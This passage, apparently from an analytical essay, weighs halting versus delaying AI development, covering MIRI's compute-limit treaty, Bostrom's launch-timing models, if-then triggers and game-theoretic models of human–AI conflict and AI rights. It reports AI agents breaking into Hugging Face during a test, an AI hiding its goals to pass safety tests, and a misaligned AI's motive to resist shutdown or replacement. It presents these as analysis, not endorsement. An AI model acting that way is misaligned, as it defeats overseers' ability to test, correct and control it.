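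Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student looked to the others, who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. As Grace (2021) restates his claim, no development in AI will prove the danger clearly enough to create such common knowledge.

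Yudkowsky argues that technical progress will not settle the disagreement over whether AGI is near, because even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also listed signs that leading scientists said would convince them AGI was near, including an AI that seemed smart in conversation. ChatGPT arguably met that test in 2022, but the disagreement continued.

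A disaster may not persuade people to halt AI development either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that humans survive will probably involve a much weaker system, and people can draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, AI companies might say that they urgently needed to build better AI for defence. They cite Covid as a precedent, because governments left research that makes viruses more dangerous largely unrestricted even though experts could not rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. In *The Lemoine Effect*, also on the book's website, they add that small early incidents can make researchers less worried about later ones.

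Others would rather wait for better evidence. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that much stronger action may eventually be warranted, but only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

As part of his fire-alarm argument, Yudkowsky predicted that people would never be able to act on the danger of AI before the end without fear of looking foolish. The events of 2026 make that prediction look too strong. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a former Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon warned on X that AI could end humanity. Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A second Fortune article (2026) took the reactions of Senators Bernie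 Sanders and Ted Cruz as signs that politicians could now discuss extinction openly.

But people who hear a fire alarm agree on what to do, and there was no such agreement about the AI warnings in 2026. OpenAI paused only part of its work, and other companies still thought that none of them could slow down alone. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action, and by that standard these warnings have not succeeded yet. Still, people who were waiting for evidence now have to explain why a break-in by AI agents is not enough, and what evidence would be.

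### What would stop, and when it could resume

The MIRI agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers had already exceeded the ban's threshold by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would be far worse than one set too low.

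The book's website has its own draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Both drafts would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2025, into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, so the rule would affect few individuals.

Both drafts also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think research bans are normally a bad idea but consider this one unavoidable, because better methods would let AI become more capable without larger training runs. The treaty's governing council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

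Neither draft has an end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems successfully for years and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop the AI. They think this could take decades. Development would resume only if governments judged that these conditions had been met. Under the book's treaty, members would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The treaty allows force as a last resort against anyone who builds superintelligence regardless.

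### The same argument in 2023

If nobody knows where the danger starts, the argument seems to apply to every model ever built. Its supporters were already making it in March 2023, when Yudkowsky called in TIME for the world to shut down AI development. The campaign group PauseAI proposed allowing models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, only if developers could guarantee their safety. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and people have been able to use the better models. A critic can say that the argument deserves little trust now because it would have stopped all of them.

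One answer is that surviving a gamble does not show that it was safe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of rolls remaining is always twenty, even just before the last roll.

This works for a die because its odds are known, but nobody knows the odds for AI. Suppose each new generation of models carries either a 20% or a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the two seem equally likely at first. The chance of getting through five generations safely is 33% in the first case and 95% in the second. After five safe generations, the probability that the true risk is 20% falls from a half to about a quarter. On these assumptions, the safe years since 2023 are evidence against the pessimists.

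Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the risk is not spread evenly over the generations of models. They think it begins when an AI becomes able to defeat humanity, and that models below that level would have been safe whether or not their argument is correct. But if the safety of earlier models cannot count against the argument, the argument cannot show when the danger begins either. The first three premises then recommend stopping at every date, and only the fourth distinguishes between dates, because it makes each year of delay harmful. People who accept all this can admit that a halt in 2023 would have come too early, but they think stopping too late would be a far worse mistake. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much an early halt gives up.

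### Whether safety research needs the advanced systems

A halt might also stop the research needed to end it safely. Cold Takes describes a "lab mice problem", in which current AI may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers most need to study, such as skilled deception, much as doctors could not learn all of human medicine from mice. More advanced systems might also do the research themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 years of work in a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for pausing late partly because of the value of working on advanced systems.

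Scher and colleagues answer that the first AI systems to match human researchers may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires those systems to be aligned already, or controllable enough to do useful work even if they are misaligned. They accept that it might succeed, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that more capable AI would not remove the main barriers to automating alignment research. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sees a real chance of success but also several plausible ways to fail.

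Under a halt, researchers would still have today's models, which they are far from understanding. But large experiments that retrain those models would need an exemption from the book's treaty, so some safety work would slow down too. Scher and colleagues say that alignment research has made little progress so far. That is a reason not to build more capable systems, but also a reason to doubt that researchers working without them would ever meet the conditions for ending the halt.

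If the objection is right, the best time to stop is later than MIRI thinks, when AI is capable enough to help but not yet able to take control. Choosing that moment requires knowing roughly how capable AI must be to take control, and MIRI's case depends on the claim that nobody knows this.

### Ord on a ban

People can support a ban without expecting disaster soon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks self-improving AI will probably not cause an explosion in capability. His median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. Yet in an interview recorded in July 2026, he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence and thought one feasible. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause suggests that development will restart by default, whereas ending a moratorium requires a decision.

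Ord said that many people who call a ban impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day. The United States and the Soviet Union had to prove to each other that they were giving up bombers, and eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. Rival countries might destroy matching numbers of AI chips in the same way. Ord also thinks that moral norms can help keep people from breaking a ban. Most researchers do not want to clone humans, for example, even though nobody inspects every laboratory for it.

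He worries that politicians who hear "we don't know when" will take it as permission to carry on. If some experts expect a volcano to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more, the town below needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to finish them. Ord calculates that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

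Part of Ord's optimism conflicts with the third premise of the case for halting now. He expects the United States and China to become more willing to agree as AI advances, because leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of imagining it. If so, a ban may be easier to negotiate later, even though there will be more chips to count. But this depends on gradual progress. Ord warns that if five years of progress happened in one year, society could miss the smaller failures that would otherwise have led it to act.

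## The case for pressing on and pausing late

An early halt gives up whatever more capable AI would have done for people in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play that game are not already dying.

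Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. In the terms of window theory, he thinks humans can do most about the danger once the system exists but is not yet in general use. MIRI fears that the window may have closed by then.

He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. An "impersonal" view would also count everyone who might live in the future, but he leaves that for later work.

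### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

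(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 98.6%.

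These limits are high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He also said it would be misleading to read the 97% as a risk that people should accept.

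### How long to wait for a safer system

Developers can also delay the launch to do more safety work, which makes it safer, but people die during the delay. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times today's rate, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life.

Suppose safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk every year, so that the risk shrinks at the continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). A short delay then lowers the risk p in proportion to rp. It also loses a share of people in proportion to m₀, each of whom had a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The survivors get a small amount back, in proportion to m₁, because they live through the delay as well. The gain and the loss balance when the risk has fallen to

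p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the starting risk p₀ is above p*, the best delay is (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*) years. If it is below p*, it is best to launch at once. The table gives p* for four rates of safety progress, with the best delay for four starting risks.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
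| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, a decade of waiting removes less than a tenth of it, while at the assumed death rate more than a fifth of the people alive at the start die. If it falls by 90% a year, two years remove 99% of it, and waiting longer gains little. Intermediate rates favour the longest delays, because safety improves fast enough to justify waiting but takes longer to reach the point where further delay gains little.

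The risk at launch can still be very large. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%.

### Discounting and caution

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future as much weight as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years, usually by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to about 44%.

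Discounting lengthens the best delay most when safety progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If progress is 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years with or without discounting.

The prospect of a better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. If the starting risk is 50% and safety improves by 10% a year, doubling the quality of life after the launch cuts the best delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. This effect is limited, because people still want the best chance of reaching that life, however good it is. At the same rates of progress and discounting, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. When the gap in quality is large enough, discounting favours launching sooner, because impatient people want the better life now.

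Bostrom then allows for caution, because ten more years probably mean less to someone who already expects to live for centuries than to someone who expects thirty years. He takes the discounted, quality-adjusted years a person can expect and raises them to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics. This lengthens the 6.7-year delay to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 21%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still 18%.

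That is mild caution. Someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling the value of their remaining life. Bostrom observes that few people would take this bet at even odds, and it isn't obvious that many more would take it at 60 to 40.

### Why the pause should come late

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. AGI does not exist yet, so researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

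In his multiphase model, safety work done after AGI becomes available removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. Safety work in the first 1.3 years removes almost half of the risk that remained when AGI became available.

If AGI arrives in five years and safety improves by 10% a year until then, the best pause once it arrives is 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if today's risk is 50%, and three years if it is 80%. If AGI takes 20 years instead, giving safety researchers longer to prepare, the best pause is never more than 3.6 months.

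These answers largely repeat the model's assumptions. The most common pauses in Bostrom's results are 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, which are exactly the points at which he assumes that safety progress slows down. The model shows that a late pause is best if safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, but it provides no evidence that research will speed up, and MIRI's researchers doubt that it will.

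If the burst is real, it is also a reason to hurry beforehand. Suppose developers in the five-year case could build AGI as early as they liked, and the risk today is 50%. Their best plan would be to build it immediately, then pause for about four years. They would still launch 11 months sooner than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. Systems just short of AGI might spread biological weapons or help to start a war. If AGI were available now with a 20% risk, doubling the ordinary death rate would cut the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months. A medical breakthrough would lengthen the best pause. If death rates fell before the launch to the level Bostrom expects afterwards, and people discounted the future by only 1.5% a year, it would be about five years.

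### Tests instead of a date

Unlike the earlier models, Bostrom's last version assumes that developers don't know the risk. When AGI arrives, the chance of catastrophe could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Tests soon expose a system with a 95% risk. But a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so the tests barely distinguish between them.

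The best plan is then for developers to base the launch date on test results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In the five-year case, adding tests raises the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Tests can also shorten the pause. In one scenario where AGI is available immediately, the average pause falls from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average risk at launch increases slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off because fewer of them die waiting.

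As Bostrom says, tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. The results also have to reflect how risky a system is. His model assumes that riskier systems fail more often, but an AI that was hiding its goals would try to pass. The most dangerous systems might then have some of the best records, for the same reason that a rising state's good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong.

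### Whose lives count

The most common objection is that the models leave out everyone not yet born. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially strange from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters a great deal. Häggström thinks Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions by saying they only follow from an assumption, while politicians and AI companies use them as a guide.

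A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a better moral view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to all possible future people. The critic answered that governments can think extinction terrible without giving future people equal weight, since most politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive could expect a happy life.

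Earlier models show how much depends on this choice. According to Bostrom, most previous work took the impersonal view. He cites a model that Binder published in 2021, which weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the continuing risk that something else, such as a pandemic, destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when further safety work raises the chance of a successful launch at the same proportional rate as this background risk lowers the chance of surviving until then. If h is the yearly background risk of extinction and the danger from AI shrinks at the rate r, humanity should launch when that danger has fallen to

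h/(h + r).

This closely resembles Bostrom's formula, except that the chance of human extinction replaces an individual's chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5% a year. If the background risk of extinction is instead 0.1% a year, and safety improves by 10% a year, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 29 years.

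A reader of Bostrom's paper tested an intermediate position by recalculating the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress that cuts it by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk would fall to about 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The case for launching quickly therefore depends on people caring almost exclusively about those alive now.

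In a 2024 model that Bostrom also cites, the economist Charles Jones assumes that AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. A planner chooses how long to keep the AI running. That choice depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, more growth is not worth much risk. But if AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept far more total risk. Jones therefore supports Bostrom on one point, that longer lives can justify risks that greater wealth cannot.

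On the person-affecting view, older and sicker people should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off also favours launching sooner. That would change if life beyond about 70 added little value, a view he considers and rejects.

### A 97% risk for everyone, or death for 97%

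In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of people expected to die. The reader who had recalculated the basic model concluded from this that if the launch-or-never model justifies a 97% chance that everybody dies, it also justifies killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but the reader argued that the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas the surviving 3% could have descendants.

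Bostrom replied that the simple model covers only life expectancy and that his later models include other factors. He also said that killing a random group of people might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were equal. The certain deaths would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some think is bad in itself.

The reader accepted the point about inequality but thought the objection still applied to the later models. By the same reasoning, launching at a 20% risk is equivalent to killing a fifth of humanity, more than 1.6 billion people. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is also hard to apply here, because launching a system with a known 20% risk is an act by its developers. The objection shows that life expectancy alone cannot settle how large a risk is acceptable, but it does not show that every gamble is wrong,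 since people accept small risks to others all the time.

A related complaint is that a patient can consent to surgery, but nobody has asked most of the world about superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. Bostrom partly answered a similar criticism by saying that studying the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision. But that leaves out the fact that the patient who gains from surgery also bears its risk, whereas an early launch would help the old partly at the expense of the young.

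Readers also pointed to outcomes that the models leave out. Superintelligence might leave people alive but in permanent servitude to whoever controls it, or extend the lives only of the rich. Either possibility weakens the case for launching early. Medicine that extended lives without superintelligence would weaken it too. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although Bostrom admits that it could delay the best launch date considerably. In his basic model, if safety improves by 10% a year, doubling remaining life expectancy to 80 years would cut the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to 10%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay would rise from 8 months to about six and a half years.

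### Stopping at the last moment

Bostrom's advice also depends on developers being able to stop at the right time. One reader compared this advice to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls the timing, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He considers three ways to pause. A leading developer could use its lead to do extra safety work. This pause would need no new law, but it would end when a competitor caught up. A government could impose a moratorium, which could last longer but might move the work to the military. Or countries could agree on a prohibition, which might prevent that move to the military but could also become permanent.

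He finds the first way the most attractive, but when he wrote the paper, leading developers were at most a few months ahead. A lead of that size might allow a pause of 3.6 months. A pause of 1.3 years or more, which is often best in his model when the risk is high, would need rivals to stop too, under an agreement negotiated well beforehand.

The models also leave out any chance that AGI causes a catastrophe before developers launch it. During the pause, researchers study it in confinement, and the only dangers are ordinary causes of death and other technologies. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, each month of the late pause adds risk, which cancels part of the benefit of having the real system to study.

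A pause can also come too early. Bostrom worries that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. That was a reasonable fear about the pause campaigners wanted in 2023. A reader replied that this outcome seems much less likely for a pause in 2026.

The reader who raised the 97% objection also argued that the models would always imply further delay: if the best delay is three years today, it will still be three years when someone reruns the calculation next year. This does not follow in the basic model, because the risk falls in the meantime while the risk level at which to launch stays the same. Bostrom does see a similar danger in human behaviour. When the launch date arrives, people may decide "not today", like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

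### Triggers

Developers already have a practical way to tie policy to evidence. They can use a trigger, which is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a pause, a limit or a new safeguard. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protections in place or will stop until they are.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how this works in some developers' published safety frameworks. The developer names in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and then tests for them. In one kind of test, novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference in their success shows how much the model helps.

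Triggers are attractive because they restrict development very little until the danger appears. They also offer an answer to Yudkowsky's argument that no event will serve as a fire alarm for AI. If people may not recognise an alarm when it comes, they can agree beforehand on what will count as one. A developer that has publicly promised to stop will also find it harder to explain the evidence away later, when stopping would mean losing customers.

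But a trigger works only if someone can measure the condition, and detection lag, the delay in noticing a new ability, may mean that the trigger goes off too late. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes a related problem. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that the risk cannot be above a certain level, and a model's failure on a test of a dangerous skill is evidence that it lacks the skill. Once a model passes every available test, developers can no longer use the tests to show that it is below the threshold, and they have to decide whether to treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop. The essay suggests using unsolved problems as new tests, though failing those would show only that a model is below a very high level.

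A trigger can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before.

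Acting on a forecast makes up for some of the detection lag, because the company does not have to wait until the danger is visible. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a test result, and here the company that makes the forecast is also subject to the restrictions. A developer under more pressure from competitors could make a forecast that lets it avoid them.

### A shared limit on capability

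If each developer sets its own triggers, the developer with the strictest ones falls behind. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all the leading labs would share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs promise not to cross agreed levels of capability until researchers can better understand and monitor their models, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*.

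Pachocki wanted to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A lower score means better prediction. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's more recent models score below 0.8, and Pachocki said this was where powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear. He argued that perplexity had remained reliable while ordinary benchmarks went out of date within months, so it would avoid the problem of models that pass every test.

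A week later, on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a broader proposal. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and to require labs to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

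This proposal resembles Bostrom's policy of launching only on good evidence, but it would apply repeatedly during development, not just once before a release. A dangerous system would therefore be less likely to exist before anyone paused. The proposal also has a different aim from Bostrom's models, which treat an aligned superintelligence as a success. Altman and Brockman wrote that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, the evidence needed for the last steps might never come, and a series of late pauses could become the open-ended halt that MIRI wants.

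Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought labs could easily game it and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

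Kaplan's last point is a serious problem for the proposal. A model can become much better at long tasks through practice without becoming better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable, and their scores would not show it. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this gap by limiting the computing power used for any further training, including reinforcement learning. But a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models as training methods improve, whereas a limit on perplexity would still apply to a model that reached the same score with less computing power. Labs that wanted to close both gaps would need at least two limits, and they would have to agree on the level of each.

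## The case for changing the power shift instead of stopping it

MIRI wants to stop AI development now, and Bostrom wants to stop it shortly before release. A third group of writers thinks the aim should be to change the power shift rather than to choose the moment to stop it. They would make the shift slower, smaller or less threatening, so that neither side has much reason to strike early. This would also limit the harm from false windows, since people with less to fear from waiting are less likely to act on a mistaken forecast.

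States would also struggle to choose when to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an analyst at the think tank RAND doubts that the United States and China could deter each other by threatening to attack each other's AI programmes, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

### Better measurement and a cap on growth

Goldstein identifies causes of war between humans and AI and proposes a remedy for each. One cause is disagreement about who would win. Suppose the two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If humans put their chance of winning at 0.7, they will accept no less than 0.6 of the prize. If the AI puts its chance at 0.6, it will accept no less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both.

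Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because humans and AI have no record of past wars to learn from, and people who regard AI as a docile tool may feel certain of victory. He suggests war games, better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, and more research into how models work internally. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence in similar ways to humans, so that both sides reach similar estimates.

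Better measurement would help humans recognise a false window, but it would not solve the commitment problem, which arises in Fearon's model even when both sides know the odds exactly. It could also strengthen the motive to act early if it convinced doubtful governments that AI was about to overtake them.

To address power shifts, Goldstein suggests limiting how fast capability grows and preventing AI systems from improving AI. Extending the two-year example to a third year, with a third prize worth 1, shows why a slower shift helps. The rising side still makes the offers, and the winner of a war still takes all the remaining prizes. If the declining side would win a war now with probability 0.7, that war is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.0 to it.

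Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.5 next year and stays there. From next year on, it could expect 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. Even if the rising side gives up the whole first prize, peace is worth only 1.9, so the declining side fights. Now suppose its chance falls to 0.6 next year and reaches 0.5 only in the final year. From next year on, it could expect 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so peace can be worth 2.1 and there is no war. The declining side loses just as much power in the end, but slowly enough for the rising side to compensate it along the way.

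A cap works only if the declining side believes it will hold. For now humans run the training, so they can agree on a cap among themselves without needing a promise from any AI. Once AI systems could train their successors without permission, the cap would depend on their consent, and a bargain over self-improvement would itself shift power.

Preventing AI from improving AI would also mean stopping something developers already do. People who disagree about how fast AI will change the world support a weaker rule. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) recommend preventing only *unmonitored* self-improvement, and they also call for independent audits and more openness from developers.

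### Whether a cap is a halt under another name

A cap on the level of capability becomes a halt once developers reach it, while a cap on the rate of growth lets them continue but makes them pause whenever they use up the year's allowance. Governments would have to count chips, inspect training runs and compare models from different companies to enforce either cap. A government that could not enforce a halt would probably have trouble enforcing a cap too, although companies would have less reason to cheat because they would be giving up less.

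Whether a limit slows AI development or halts it also depends on what governments limit. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cited, developers under a fixed limit on computing power could each year train a model that would have needed about three times the limit a year earlier. MIRI's proposed treaty also restricts research into better training methods. Without that restriction, its limit on computing power would slow AI development more than halt it.

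Goldstein gives no figure for a safe rate of growth, and it would be hard to find one. Powell's model gives the largest shift in the chance of victory that two sides can tolerate, but test scores do not show how far a year's progress moves that chance. Governments that set a very low rate because of this uncertainty would end up close to MIRI's position.

### A place for AI systems in human institutions

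Goldstein's remaining remedies would make the shift less threatening. He suggests making AI systems citizens of existing countries, or creating a democratic AI state, because democracies almost never fight one another. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, which would at least provide a border where fighting might stop. Human enemies often limit their wars by stopping at obvious places such as coastlines, or by sparing each other's civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or borders of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so a war with them could easily become total.

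These measures could reduce the damage of a war more reliably than they could prevent one. Votes and land would give AI systems more power, and humans would have to trust them not to use it to get still more. An AI citizen could also make millions of copies of itself, which would complicate voting.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. They think political rights are probably unnecessary. They accept that banning dangerous AI might be wise if it were feasible, but ask what the law can do if such systems appear anyway.

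Under current law an AI is its developer's property, so a misaligned AI can expect its developer to replace it and has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it achieves little, because it already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer peace to mutual attack. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

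The obvious remedy is a right not to be shut down, which can work with these numbers. Humans make an AI that does not fight back work for them instead of destroying it, and they give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to treat it better. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a lone attacker could gain only 3,999, humans would have less than 3,000 left after giving the AI the 1,000 it needs.

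An AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise. Humans lose something whenever they keep it, and if they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a motive to break it early. A contract not to attack each other has a similar flaw, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small trades. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for some computing power to use as it likes. If either side cheats, the other can sue. In their model each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. Trading also gives the AI property to lose, so fines can deter it from fraud or violence.

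### When trade is worth more than conquest

Trade keeps the peace in this model only if both sides expect it to last. If each trade had a 1% chance of being the last, an AI could expect about 100 trades, worth 300 in all. That chance would have to be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more than 5,000. An AI that thought a future government might repeal its rights could therefore still prefer to attack. Impatience has the same effect. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI that gave less weight to later trades would generally just need more of them, but no number of trades would be enough for an AI that was impatient enough.

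Fear can still cause a war. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so it attacks even if it has contract rights. The rights remove the temptation to attack a peaceful partner, but each side must still believe the other will be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein answer that law helps here, because it gives millions of people shared expectations about how others will behave.

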